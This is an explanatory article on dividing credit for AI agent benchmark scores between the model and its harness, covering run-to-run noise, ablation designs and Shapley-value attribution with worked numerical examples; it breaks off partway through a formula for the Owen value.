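# Measuring how much an AI result owes to the model, the harness and the people involved

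## What it means to divide a result between a model and the system around it

AI systems that write software, prove theorems or search for security flaws usually consist of a language model and a lot of ordinary software around it. People choose the task, set the system up and check the output, and somebody pays for the computing time. A proof, a discovered bug or a benchmark score (the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a system solves) depends on all of these, but leaderboards tend to print one number beside a model's name. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, object that readers then credit the model with gains that came from the surrounding software. This mistake can be costly for a company deciding which model to buy, and it misleads anyone trying to predict what the next model can do.

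### A coding agent and its parts

Django is an open-source toolkit for building websites, and its Paginator class splits a long list into pages. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, is to change that class so that programs can loop over the pages directly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this task to Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized language model that anyone can download.

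The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program itself. For the Paginator task, Qwen3-32B produced, among other things, the text of a shell command telling the operating system to search through files. A separate program, nano-agent, ran the command, added the output to the conversation and called the model again, repeating this process until the attempt ended.

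Software of that kind is the harness, also known as a scaffold: the prompts, tools, memory, control loop, checkers and stopping rules that turn a model into a working system. An agent is the model and the harness together. (The word has a second use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from one of the large AI companies, distinguishes the agent harness from the "evaluation harness", which hands out the tasks and grades the answers.)

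A component is one separable part of a harness, such as a search tool or a prompt that tells the model to plan first. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, sort components by six jobs: turning terminal output and other signals into usable text, choosing which text goes into each call, running the loop, executing the model's commands, storing files and history, and checking the work. These jobs overlap in practice. Memory, for example, can be treated as part of the stored history or as part of choosing text for the next call, so two people may count different numbers of components in the same harness.

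A minimal harness is the simplest wrapper in which the model can attempt the task, and it serves as the baseline. Nano-agent is close to one. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness had tools but did not retry failed tool calls, compress long conversations or check the model's work. Their full version did all three and could also roll back to a saved state.

An attempt is one complete try at a task, whether or not anyone reports it. A budget is a limit on the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), computing time or money that the system may use. Budgets in different units are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps, while *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) capped processor time but did not meter the model's own text generation.

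### Three questions about one input

With these terms a result becomes a function of four inputs:

S = f(M, H, P, B)

M is the model, H the harness and B the budget. P stands for the people who chose the task, wrote the instructions, stepped in or checked the output. S is the average score over many attempts, since any single attempt is partly luck. Zhang and colleagues write the score as a function of the model and the harness alone, which is reasonable as long as the experimenter holds everything else fixed. But a richer harness often makes more calls to the model, so changing H can easily change B too.

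Asking how much the harness mattered can mean three things. It can mean how much difference the harness made, which is f(M, full harness, P, B) − f(M, minimal harness, P, B), in percentage points, for that model, those people and that budget. It can also mean what share of the result to credit to the harness, as when co-inventors divide the credit for a patent. That share depends on a rule for dividing credit, and no experiment supplies the rule. Finally, it can mean whether the result was achievable without the harness. That depends on the other ways to get it, such as a plainer harness with more attempts, a different model, or a competent programmer working for an afternoon.

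The Paginator task shows the difference between whether a model can solve a task and how much a harness improves its success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, one of which solved the task. The model could therefore solve it without an elaborate harness, and that would still be true if a richer harness doubled the success rate. Neither result would be enough to divide the credit by percentage.

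### Two models in two harnesses

The scores in this table are invented.

| | Minimal harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 40% |
| Strong model | 50% | 60% |

Moving from the weak model in the minimal harness to the strong model in the full one raises the score by 50 points. Suppose the developers improve the harness first. The score goes from 10% to 40%, so the harness is worth 30 points, and the better model then adds 20. If they change the model first, the model is worth 40 points and the harness only 10. All four figures are correct. The team that built the harness could claim 60% of the improvement and the team that trained the model could claim 80%, both from the same table. (The starting 10% belongs to neither upgrade, which is why dividing an improvement is a different exercise from dividing a score.)

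The order matters because of interaction: the effect of one part depends on which other parts, or which model, are present. Its size here is the harness effect with the strong model minus the harness effect with the weak one:

(60 − 50) − (40 − 10) = −20 points

Subtracting one model effect from the other gives the same figure, (60 − 40) − (50 − 10) = −20. With no interaction, the strong model in the full harness would have scored 80%.

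A negative interaction suggests that the two upgrades partly duplicate each other. For example, a harness that runs the tests and returns the failures to the model helps most when the model makes many errors that tests can catch. But a negative interaction is fairly weak evidence of duplication when scores are already high, because gains are measured in percentage points and the strong model has fewer failures left to fix. The full harness turns a third of the weak model's failures into successes (30 out of 90). If it had also fixed a third of the strong model's 50 failures, the gain would have been about 17 points, and the interaction would still have been −13.

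A model and a harness can interact so that the same change of harness raises one model's score and lowers another's. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, switching from nano-agent to a richer harness, R2E-Gym, raised DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 34.4% but lowered Devstral-2's from 63.5% to 34.9%. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym.

### When the score is zero without either

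So far the floor has been a weak model in a minimal harness. Suppose instead that the floor is no model and no harness. Without a harness, the model cannot access the Django files, and without a model, nano-agent has no commands to execute. The score is therefore zero if either is missing and, say, 60% with both. Removing either one lowers the score by 60 points, so the two losses add up to 120 points, twice the score itself. If the model and harness are added one at a time, whichever is added second gets credit for all 60 points.

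The model's percentage share of the result is undefined here until somebody chooses a convention for dividing it. One convention is an even split, which is what the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would give. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) connects this rule with the way the law apportions harm among several causes.

A common comparison is with a rectangle. Nobody can say how much of its area is due to its width, because the area is a product and is zero if either side is zero. CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021), an essay on genes and education, attributes the comparison to the neuroscientist Donald Hebb. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but each side's share of that sum depends on the unit of length. If a rectangle measures 2 by 8 centimetres, the longer side accounts for three quarters of the logarithm of the area.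 In half-centimetres the same rectangle measures 4 by 16, and the longer side accounts for two thirds.

Geneticists ran into this problem when they tried to divide human traits between heredity and environment. Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), argued that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much each contributed to an individual outcome. If two men lay bricks for a wall, an observer can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to judge who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

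Lewontin's point still allows credit to be divided when each cause makes a separate contribution. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Each produces its own force, so physicists can work out which contributes more. Similarly, two agents that work through separate lists of bugs are like the two bricklayers, and counting the bugs each one fixed divides their output fairly. A model and its harness are much more like the bricklayer and the man who mixes the mortar, because they produce the result jointly and there are no separate contributions to count.

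Scientists have often responded by asking instead how much each factor contributes to the variation among many outcomes, using a statistical method called analysis of variance. This can be sensible. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, shows that differences in area within a group of rectangles can come entirely from differences in length, although no single rectangle owes its area more to length than to width.

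Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample, and the invented table shows how much it can change. If the four systems appear on a leaderboard in equal numbers, the choice of model accounts for 64% of the variance in scores, the choice of harness for 29% and their interaction for 7%. If nine in ten entries use the weak model, with the two harnesses still equally common, the model's share falls to 28% and the harness's rises to 69%, though each system performs exactly as before. The analysis would recover the number of points a harness adds from any mix of entries only if the harness added the same number to every model.

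Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. A grid of scores for each model in each harness is the same kind of table. Zhang and colleagues propose a variance analysis for agents, but they acknowledge that the result depends on which harnesses the experimenter samples, and they list this among their open questions. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, extends the criticism by arguing that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength even for whole populations.

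Some philosophers doubt that causal contribution comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) considers a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen ranks above the lightning if the measure is how necessary each was, because a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. The lightning ranks higher if the measure is how nearly sufficient each was, because forests are always full of oxygen and rarely burn. Baron and colleagues conclude that people should use the underlying quantities directly, without treating any of them as the degree of causation. This seems right for AI results. A developer deciding whether to build a harness can use the fact that it adds 30 points to one model and 10 to another, but would get no help from a claim that it deserves 40% of the credit.

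### Scores that change on a rerun

All of these subtractions assume stable scores, but the same system scores differently when it is run again. The two runs on the Paginator task used identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. They matched for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across 60,000 attempts, Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged system's scores typically spanned several points over ten full runs, from 2.2 for the most stable system to 6.0 for the least. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single machine-learning task 52 times with each of six pairings of model and harness. The typical spread within a pairing (a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their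 accuracy measure) exceeded the whole range between the six averages (0.0095). This variation can obscure small differences between models. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart, while each varied by about 0.025 between runs.

A difference therefore needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a difference of +0.0035 with an interval from −0.0005 to +0.0074. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference but do not prove that there is none. If the invented scores came from one attempt at each of 100 tasks and were statistically independent, the strong model's 10-point gain from the full harness would have an interval of about −4 to +24. Comparing the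 harnesses task by task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparisons between models, usually narrows the interval; by a rule of thumb in Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it would shrink to roughly 0 to 20. The interaction combines four noisy scores, so its interval is wider, at −38 to −2 without the task-by-task comparison. Repeated runs also narrow these intervals, but many may be needed. For a system of middling variability, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each system and a 1-point improvement about 36. Wang points out that reruns do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, since another equally good set might have favoured the other system.

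## Removing parts of the harness

Developers who say that a planning prompt or a search tool improved their agent usually support the claim with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces a component and measures the change in results. Most of the difficulty is in deciding exactly what to remove and working out why the score changed.

### From a list of components to a comparison

The experimenter starts by listing the harness's components, some of which will be impossible to remove. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes an agent that carries out simulated school-science experiments in ScienceWorld, a text environment. Its harness contains a library of skill cards, checks that block invalid or pointlessly repeated actions, a memory of the current attempt and a set of operating rules. The experimenters removed the first three in turn. They kept the rules because the agent could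 not run normally without them, and any line between the rules and the rest of the harness would have been arbitrary.

The next decision is what, if anything, should replace the removed part. If another component depends on its output, something else has to supply it. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes a system that builds benchmarks automatically. To remove the agent that selects source datasets, the experimenters passed up to three top results from a plain search straight to the next stage. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) replaces a specialised procedure for updating the agent's memory with a generic one, and the average score falls from 83.09 to 73.38. That 9.7-point drop measures the specialised procedure's advantage over that particular substitute. A cruder substitute would probably have made the specialised procedure look more valuable.

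The experimenter then runs both versions on the same tasks, with the same model and an equal budget, and subtracts the scores task by task. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific research, compares the full system with each of four reduced versions on 30 matched pairs (three models on ten tasks). Randomly flipping the signs of the 30 differences shows how often luck alone would produce an average as large as the real one. All four removals lowered the score by more than luck would explain, but the losses were too similar to rank the components by importance.

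That outcome is common because differences between components tend to be smaller than the effect of having them at all. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, ran each version of a harness for inventing algorithms ten times. Ten runs were enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gaps between components were mostly 0.01 to 0.04. Smith estimates that telling such versions apart would take 27 to 45 runs of each.

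### Three designs and what they cost

Let f(A) be the average score when the harness contains the set of components A, with the model, people and budget held fixed. The two simplest measures of component i are:

leave-one-out effect = f(all components) − f(all components except i)

add-one effect = f(minimal harness plus i) − f(minimal harness)

The leave-one-out effect is how much performance a finished system would lose without a component, and the add-one effect is how much a developer would gain by building that component first. A full factorial design runs every combination of components, so it gives both measures, as well as the component's effect when only some of the others are present.

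| Design | Configurations for n components | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Add-one | n + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Full factorial | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,024 |

Each configuration also needs repeated runs, so a full factorial experiment on ten components is rarely affordable.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) uses the add-one design on a small modular coding harness. Adding a tool registry raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 3.54 points, and adding subagents (extra copies of the agent assigned to particular tasks) raised it by 4.46. Compressing long conversations lowered the scores of both models tested. That result would not justify removing compression from a larger harness, where conversations may be long enough to need it.

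Neither simple design can separate what a component does alone from what it does in combination. For this reason, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose a factorial design in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. They tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator: a document search, a memory sheet, a validator that the agent can call, and a check that stops it from finishing with an invalid file. To halve the number of runs, they tested only 8 of the 16 combinations, those with an even number of additions. The main effect of a component is the average score with it minus the average without it. The four combinations with document search averaged 0.880 and the four without it 0.917, so search had a main effect of −0.037.

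This half-size design separates main effects from interactions between pairs of components, but it cannot separate some of those interactions from each other. It also omits every configuration with one or three additions, so it gives neither a leave-one-out nor an add-one effect. In an additional run, Ho and colleagues tested one of the missing configurations, the complete set without search, and the score rose from 0.885 to 0.911.

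The choice of tasks affects an ablation's result as much as the design does. On the easier set, where the unmodified agent already scored 0.910, the validator and the final check together added 0.007. On a harder set they added 0.061, mostly by preventing a few attempts from ending with an unusable file and a score of zero. An ablation on the easier tasks alone would have suggested that the two components were of little use.

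### Five prompts in 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a full factorial experiment on five components, each a short block of text in the model's standing instructions. The planning, memory and reflection texts are instructions to plan the next step, keep track of the facts found, and consider after each result whether the model is getting closer. The tool-use text defines commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer, and the structured-reasoning text sets out a format for the model's argument.

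The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The score, called F1, measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one, from 0 to 1. With none of the components the model scored 0.047, and with all five it scored 0.210, a gain of 0.163. Both simple measures follow from Liu's scores for a single run of each combination:

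| Component | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.210 − 0.027 = +0.183 | 0.284 − 0.047 = +0.237 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.210 − 0.142 = +0.068 | 0.099 − 0.047 = +0.052 |
| Reflection | 0.210 − 0.210 = 0.000 | 0.050 − 0.047 = +0.003 |
| Planning | 0.210 − 0.213 = −0.003 | 0.010 − 0.047 = −0.037 |
| Memory | 0.210 − 0.254 = −0.044 | 0.075 − 0.047 = +0.028 |
| Sum | +0.204 | +0.283 |

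Memory raises the score of the bare model but lowers the score of a model that already has the other four prompts. Neither column adds up to the true gain of 0.163, so dividing each effect by the total does not give its share of the improvement.

Adding the components one at a time, keeping each in place, does give steps that sum to the right total. In the order tools, reasoning, reflection, memory, planning, the steps are +0.237, −0.067, +0.054, −0.058 and −0.003, which total 0.163. But the size of a component's step depends on the order. Memory adds −0.058 in this order and +0.028 if it comes first. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each component's step over all orders.

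Some of these single-run figures change a lot when the runs are repeated. Liu reran 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds (starting numbers for the random choices in a run). Tools alone averaged 0.233 and all five components averaged 0.177. The difference of 0.056 has a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.102, so the four extra prompts probably did lower this model's score. The evidence that memory hurts is much weaker, because the version without memory averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, which makes memory's leave-one-out effect +0.007 instead of −0.044. The change of sign between adding memory first and adding it last may therefore be luck, although it also appears in the single-run scores of the larger Llama-3.1-70B (+0.018 when added first, −0.062 when added last).

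Liu also fitted a formula that gives each component a fixed value, whatever else is present. The formula accounts for 92% of the variance among the 32 scores, and Liu infers that developers can assess components independently, which seems too strong. Whether tools are present accounts for about 86% of the variance by itself, so the formula could fit well even if the other four components interacted strongly. There are signs that they do, since reasoning and reflection lowered the score by 0.067 and 0.072 when added separately to tools, but by only 0.013 when both were added. A formula that included interactions between pairs predicted left-out combinations less well, but it required estimating 16 values from 32 noisy scores.

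### Other tasks and stronger models

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same model solved 22% with tools alone, 24% with all five components and 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection. Greedy search adds the most helpful component at each step and stops when no single addition helps. By the scores in the study's table, it would have reached 43% here, since adding reflection to tools raised the score to 33% and adding reasoning then raised it to 43%. Liu, however, presents the results as a warning against greedy search, claiming that it would stop at tools alone.

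*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a better example of the problem. Adding a component called the ledger to the bare model made no measurable difference, but adding it together with a file of lessons raised the score by 0.076 on development tasks and 0.092 on new ones. A developer who tried the ledger first and kept only what helped would have discarded it.

The effects in Liu's study shrank as the models improved. With the 8B model, tools alone scored 32% higher than all five components together. With the 70B model, the best combination scored 19% higher than all five, which could be chance (p = 0.13). With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five scored 0.398. At least one effect reversed, since adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. An ablation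 result from one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Liu attributes the small differences between Haiku's scores to its greater ability, but tried only eight combinations on it, and Haiku scored below the 70B model's best of 0.441. The limit of four steps per question may have held Haiku's scores down regardless of what its prompts contained.

### When the removed part did something else as well

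Tool use has by far the largest effect in Liu's data, but this effect is the hardest to interpret. The text that introduces the search commands also contains the command for submitting an answer, so removing it takes away both the model's access to information and its normal way of answering. Liu acknowledges that this partly explains the very low scores without tools. A cleaner experiment would remove only the search commands and keep the submission command in the minimal harness.

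One way to find out why a score fell after a component was removed is to count the errors that the component is supposed to prevent. *Trace-to-Architecture* defined a target error for each component before the ablation. Across 241 tasks, the number containing the target error rose from 4 to 28 without the skill cards, from 0 to 30 without the action checks and from 14 to 48 without memory. Sixteen tasks newly ended in a fatal mistake without the checks, and in 12 of them the fatal action was the one that the check flags. This is much stronger evidence about what the checks do than a lower average score would be.

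Length is another possible confound. Removing a prompt also shortens the model's input, and a long prompt might distract a small model whatever its content. Liu tested this by replacing components with meaningless text of the same length. Two real components scored 0.198 and the equivalent padding 0.031; four real components scored 0.177 and the padding 0.024. Liu concludes that content matters and length does not. However, the padded versions scored about as badly as the versions without tools, which averaged 0.043, so the padding had apparently replaced the search instructions too. The test therefore shows only that meaningless text is a poor substitute for a search tool. A more useful test would compare tools plus padding with tools plus the other four prompts. If padding alone lowered the score from 0.233 to about 0.18, length would be enough to explain the harm.

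A component can also be useful without affecting the score. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that runs ablations on biological models, using separate copies of the code to run several experiments at once. Without those copies, its success rate stayed at 88.9%, but the average run took 78.5 minutes instead of 45.2.

### Redundancy and retuning

A leave-one-out test can make a useful component look worthless when another component does the same job. Suppose an agent has a test runner and a code reviewer that catch the same bugs. It scores 60% with both, 60% with either one alone and 40% with neither. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, though removing both would lower the score by 20 points. Add-one tests overstate each component's effect here, because they attribute the full 20 points to both the test runner and the code reviewer.

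Real harnesses seem to contain many redundant or useless components. *SHarP* (2026), a study of pruning, found that many reduced harnesses performed about as well as the full one, and several used fewer tokens. One harness kept most of its performance with every candidate module removed. On another benchmark, scores improved after some pruning but fell once too many modules were removed. Deleting several components together is therefore risky, even if separate ablations showed that each had no effect. Testing the removal of every pair would catch the problem in the example above, but it would require n(n − 1)/2 further configurations, or ten for a harness with five components.

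Harmful components can overlap too. Smith's full harness made the model follow a version of the scientific method, and scored 0.794 after 15 rounds. The score rose to 0.843 without the written predictions, 0.849 without the notes on causes, and 0.854 without the comparison of predictions with results. These gains add up to about 0.16, yet removing the whole scientific-method layer gained only 0.05. Perhaps removing any one part was enough to make a harmful routine less strict. Chance could also explain the pattern. Every leave-one-out effect is measured against the same full-system score, so a few unlucky runs of the full system would make all the removals look beneficial. The full harness also had the most variable results of any version. Experimenters should probably run the full system more often than each reduced one.

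Developers tune a harness with all its parts in place, so after a part is removed, prompts may refer to a missing tool and settings may not suit what remains. The experimenter can run the reduced harness as it stands or tune it again first. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (2026) optimises each reduced harness again. The automatic search still found improvements, though it worked less well without some of the key components.

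Rerunning an agent immediately after removing a component answers a different question from retuning the harness first. Imagine that an agent scores 60% with a search tool, 45% immediately after the tool is removed and 54% once developers have rewritten the prompts to work without it. Users would face the 15-point loss if the tool suddenly broke. The 6-point loss is the better guide to whether the developers needed the tool. Retuning has to use separate tasks from the final comparison, or the reduced harness will have an unfair advantage from being tuned on the test. Retuning also takes far more work than a rerun, and the result depends on how hard the developers try.

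### Degrees of scaffolding

An on/off test works badly for a component such as guidance, which can range from a hint to a complete script. The alternative is graded removal, which means testing several versions between full guidance and none. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, choose 10,000 training examples for a vision-language model from a pool of 665,000. They varied how much guidance on doing research its instructions contained. Each session had ten rounds of choosing data, training the model and testing it on eight benchmarks.

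| Guidance | What the agent had to do | Average score | Best session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Run the basic loop | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| List of strategies | Consider them if useful | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Summaries of research papers | Consult them if useful | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Research protocol | Justify each change with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Paper-adaptation protocol | Turn a published method into code each round | 34.0 | 34.9 |

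Optional advice made almost no difference to the score. Compulsory procedures changed it more, and in both directions. An on/off test comparing only the first and last rows would have hidden this pattern, and one comparing only the first and fourth would have made guidance look harmful. The paper-adaptation protocol also raised the share of rounds that tried a new kind of method from 27% to 67%, according to labels assigned by a language model. Its advantage in score is less certain, because its average was only 0.3 points above the open prompt's and its sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9.

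Kang and colleagues propose that researchers report results along a ladder: an open instruction, a broad prompt, a list of skills, skills the agent can execute, and finally a scripted pipeline. The same score means something different on each rung, because an agent given an open instruction has to discover a method, while one given a scripted pipeline only has to carry it out. Comparing rungs does not isolate causes, since the compulsory protocols combined several changes, including stricter record-keeping and a ban on certain easy strategies. Kang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiment which of these changes mattered.

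The version with the least harness is often the most informative and the easiest to add. Smith included one whose prompt held only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and the previous attempt. It scored 0.890, against 0.794 for the full scientific-method harness. The difference is well above the smallest gap that ten runs could detect, 0.063. On a separate set of genomic data, the gap disappeared. The best algorithm from the bare prompt scored 0.874 and the best from the full harness scored 0.877, though the full harness had used many times more tokens.

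## Dividing credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value reduces a component's many ablation effects to one number, the average gain from adding it over every order in which developers could have added the components. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to measure what playing a cooperative game is worth to each player. Here the players are the components, and their winnings are the points they add to the score.

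### The formula and its axioms

Let f(A) again be the average score when the harness contains the set of components A. With n components in all, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A that leaves out i, including the empty set, which is the minimal harness. A ∪ {i} means A with i added, so the second bracket is the gain from adding i to A. |A| is the number of components in A. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24) and 0! = 1.

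The first bracket is a weight. Shapley (1967) explains the value in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* by putting the players in a random order and crediting each with what it adds to those ahead of it. The weight is the chance that the components ahead of i are exactly those in A. Since i is equally likely to be in any position, a simpler way to do the sum by hand is to average i's gains within each size of A, then average those averages.

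Shapley's 1953 paper shows that this formula is the only one that satisfies his three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, with a rule about players who contribute nothing included in efficiency. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists that rule separately, and the resulting four-axiom version is easier to apply to a harness.

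| Axiom | What it means for a harness |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The credits add up to the full harness's score minus the minimal harness's score |
| Symmetry | Two components that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal credit, whatever they cost to build |
| Null player | A component that never changes the score gets nothing |
| Additivity | A component credited with 12 solved tasks on one benchmark and 5 on another gets 17 for both together |

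The simpler measures lack efficiency. As Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides, it is impossible to give every essential member of a group the whole result. Additivity, which seems the most technical of the four properties, can be replaced by a more intuitive requirement that a component's credit depend only on the gains it brings to each set. That requirement, efficiency and symmetry are enough to produce the same formula.

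The 1953 paper also assumes, as earlier game theory did, that a single number adequately describes what each group of players can achieve. Prompts don't quite fit this assumption, because the same components can score differently depending on the order of their text. In a preliminary test by Liu, whose 32-combination experiment supplied the ablation figures above, the best and worst orderings of the planning and tool-use texts differed by 62%. Anyone calculating Shapley values therefore has to fix the order first.

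### One value worked out in full

Liu's scores for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA cover every combination of components, so the Shapley values are exact for those runs. For example, adding tool use to the bare model raised the score by 0.237. With one other component already present, adding tool use raised it by 0.194 (planning), 0.105 (memory), 0.118 (structured reasoning) or 0.162 (reflection), an average of 0.145. The gains from adding it to larger sets are averaged the same way.

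| Other components present | Number of sets | Average gain from tool use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.183 |

The Shapley value is the mean of the last column:

(0.237 + 0.145 + 0.151 + 0.170 + 0.183) / 5 = 0.177

Each row gets a fifth of the weight, so the single comparison with the bare model counts as much as the six comparisons in the middle row combined.

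Liu gives the other values as +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. The five values add up to 0.164, which matches the full harness's gain of 0.163 apart from rounding. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, memory's value is positive (+0.015) and reflection's is much larger (+0.065), so each set of values applies only to one model on one set of questions.

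According to Liu's abstract, tool use captures 70% of the total value of the scaffold. That figure is tool use's value, 0.177, divided by 0.254, the sum of the five components' absolute values. As a share of the gain itself, 0.163, tool use accounts for 109% and the other four components together for about −9%. A share above 100% looks odd, but the 70% figure counts planning's harm as part of what the harness achieved. Reporting the values in points, without percentages, is simpler.

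### CapaBench and AgentSHAP

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP*, built CapaBench, a benchmark based on the Shapley value. Its agent has four modules: planning breaks the task into steps, reasoning decides what to do next, action turns the decision into a command, and reflection looks at what went wrong. A small model, Llama3-8B, runs all four by default. The researchers replaced it with the model under test in all 16 combinations of modules and calculated the Shapley value of the replacement in each module. They tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks.

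The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percentage points, show how much the answer depends on the task.

| Task | Llama3-8B throughout | Claude throughout | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | +1.2 | +5.7 | +66.0 | +6.9 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | +3.8 | +13.1 | +44.2 | +4.2 |
| Operating-system commands | 1.0% | 60.8% | +7.8 | +45.8 | +7.1 | −0.8 |

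A developer who could afford the better model in only one module could use a table like this to choose which one. The table divides the benefit of a better model among the agent's four modules. It assigns no credit to the harness, because those modules and the loop connecting them are present in all 16 configurations.

Yang and colleagues also used the values to assemble mixed agents, with different models in different modules. The mixed agent beat the best single model on four of the seven kinds of task, matched it on two and lost on mathematics (83.8% against 86.6%), so the scores don't fully support their claim that combining high-value modules consistently improves performance. They calculated each module's value from agents whose other modules ran on Llama3-8B or the same test model, so the values don't measure how well modules from two different strong models work together.

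*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) divides credit among an agent's tools for one answer at a time. The program runs the agent with all its tools and keeps the answer as a reference. It then runs the agent with various subsets of the tools and scores each subset by how similar its answer is to the reference, comparing the two with a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and up to eight tools, the calculator scored highest for an arithmetic question and the stock-price tool for a question about shares. The expected tool's score averaged 0.53, and irrelevant tools averaged 0.07.

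AgentSHAP measures how much each tool influences the agent's answer, using similarity to the original answer. If a faulty calculator makes the agent get a question wrong that it would have got right without the tool, the wrong answer becomes the reference and the calculator gets credit for producing it. Horovicz checked the method by removing the highest-scoring tool, which reduced "quality" by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one. But quality here also means similarity to the original answer, so the check could not have revealed this problem. AgentSHAP needs no answer key, which makes it useful for finding out which tools an agent relies on, but showing which tools make the agent better requires scores for correctness.

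### How finely to divide the harness

Shapley values depend on what counts as one component. An example in Shapley's 1967 paper makes this dependence easy to calculate. A landlord owns a cornfield, and landless peasants supply the labour. The landlord is equally likely to arrive at any point in the order, so the landlord's value is the average of the crops that 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all of the peasants would produce.

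Put the model in the landlord's place and k parts of a harness in the peasants'. If the system needs the model and every part, the score stays at zero until the last of them arrives. The model is last in one order out of every k + 1, so it gets 1/(k + 1) of the credit. If any one part would do, the model gets all the credit unless it comes first, for a share of k/(k + 1). For a system that scores 60%:

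| Parts in the harness | Model's credit if every part is necessary | Model's credit if any one part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |

From the top to the bottom of the middle column, the model's credit falls from half to a tenth, although the system performs exactly as before. The only change is that the same indispensable software is listed as nine parts instead of one. Shapley found that splitting hardly changed the values in a market of many small landowners, each holding a little land and supplying a little labour, provided that each owner was already small compared with the whole. A harness with a few parts, several of them essential, is far from meeting that condition.

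One repair is the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. It averages over fewer orders. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the only orders that count are those in which the members of each group follow one another. If component i belongs to a group of g members, and there are m groups, its Owen value is

ωᵢ = Σ Σ [ r! (m − r − 1)! / m! ] × [ t! (g − t − 1)! / g! ] × [ f(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − f(Q ∪ T) ]

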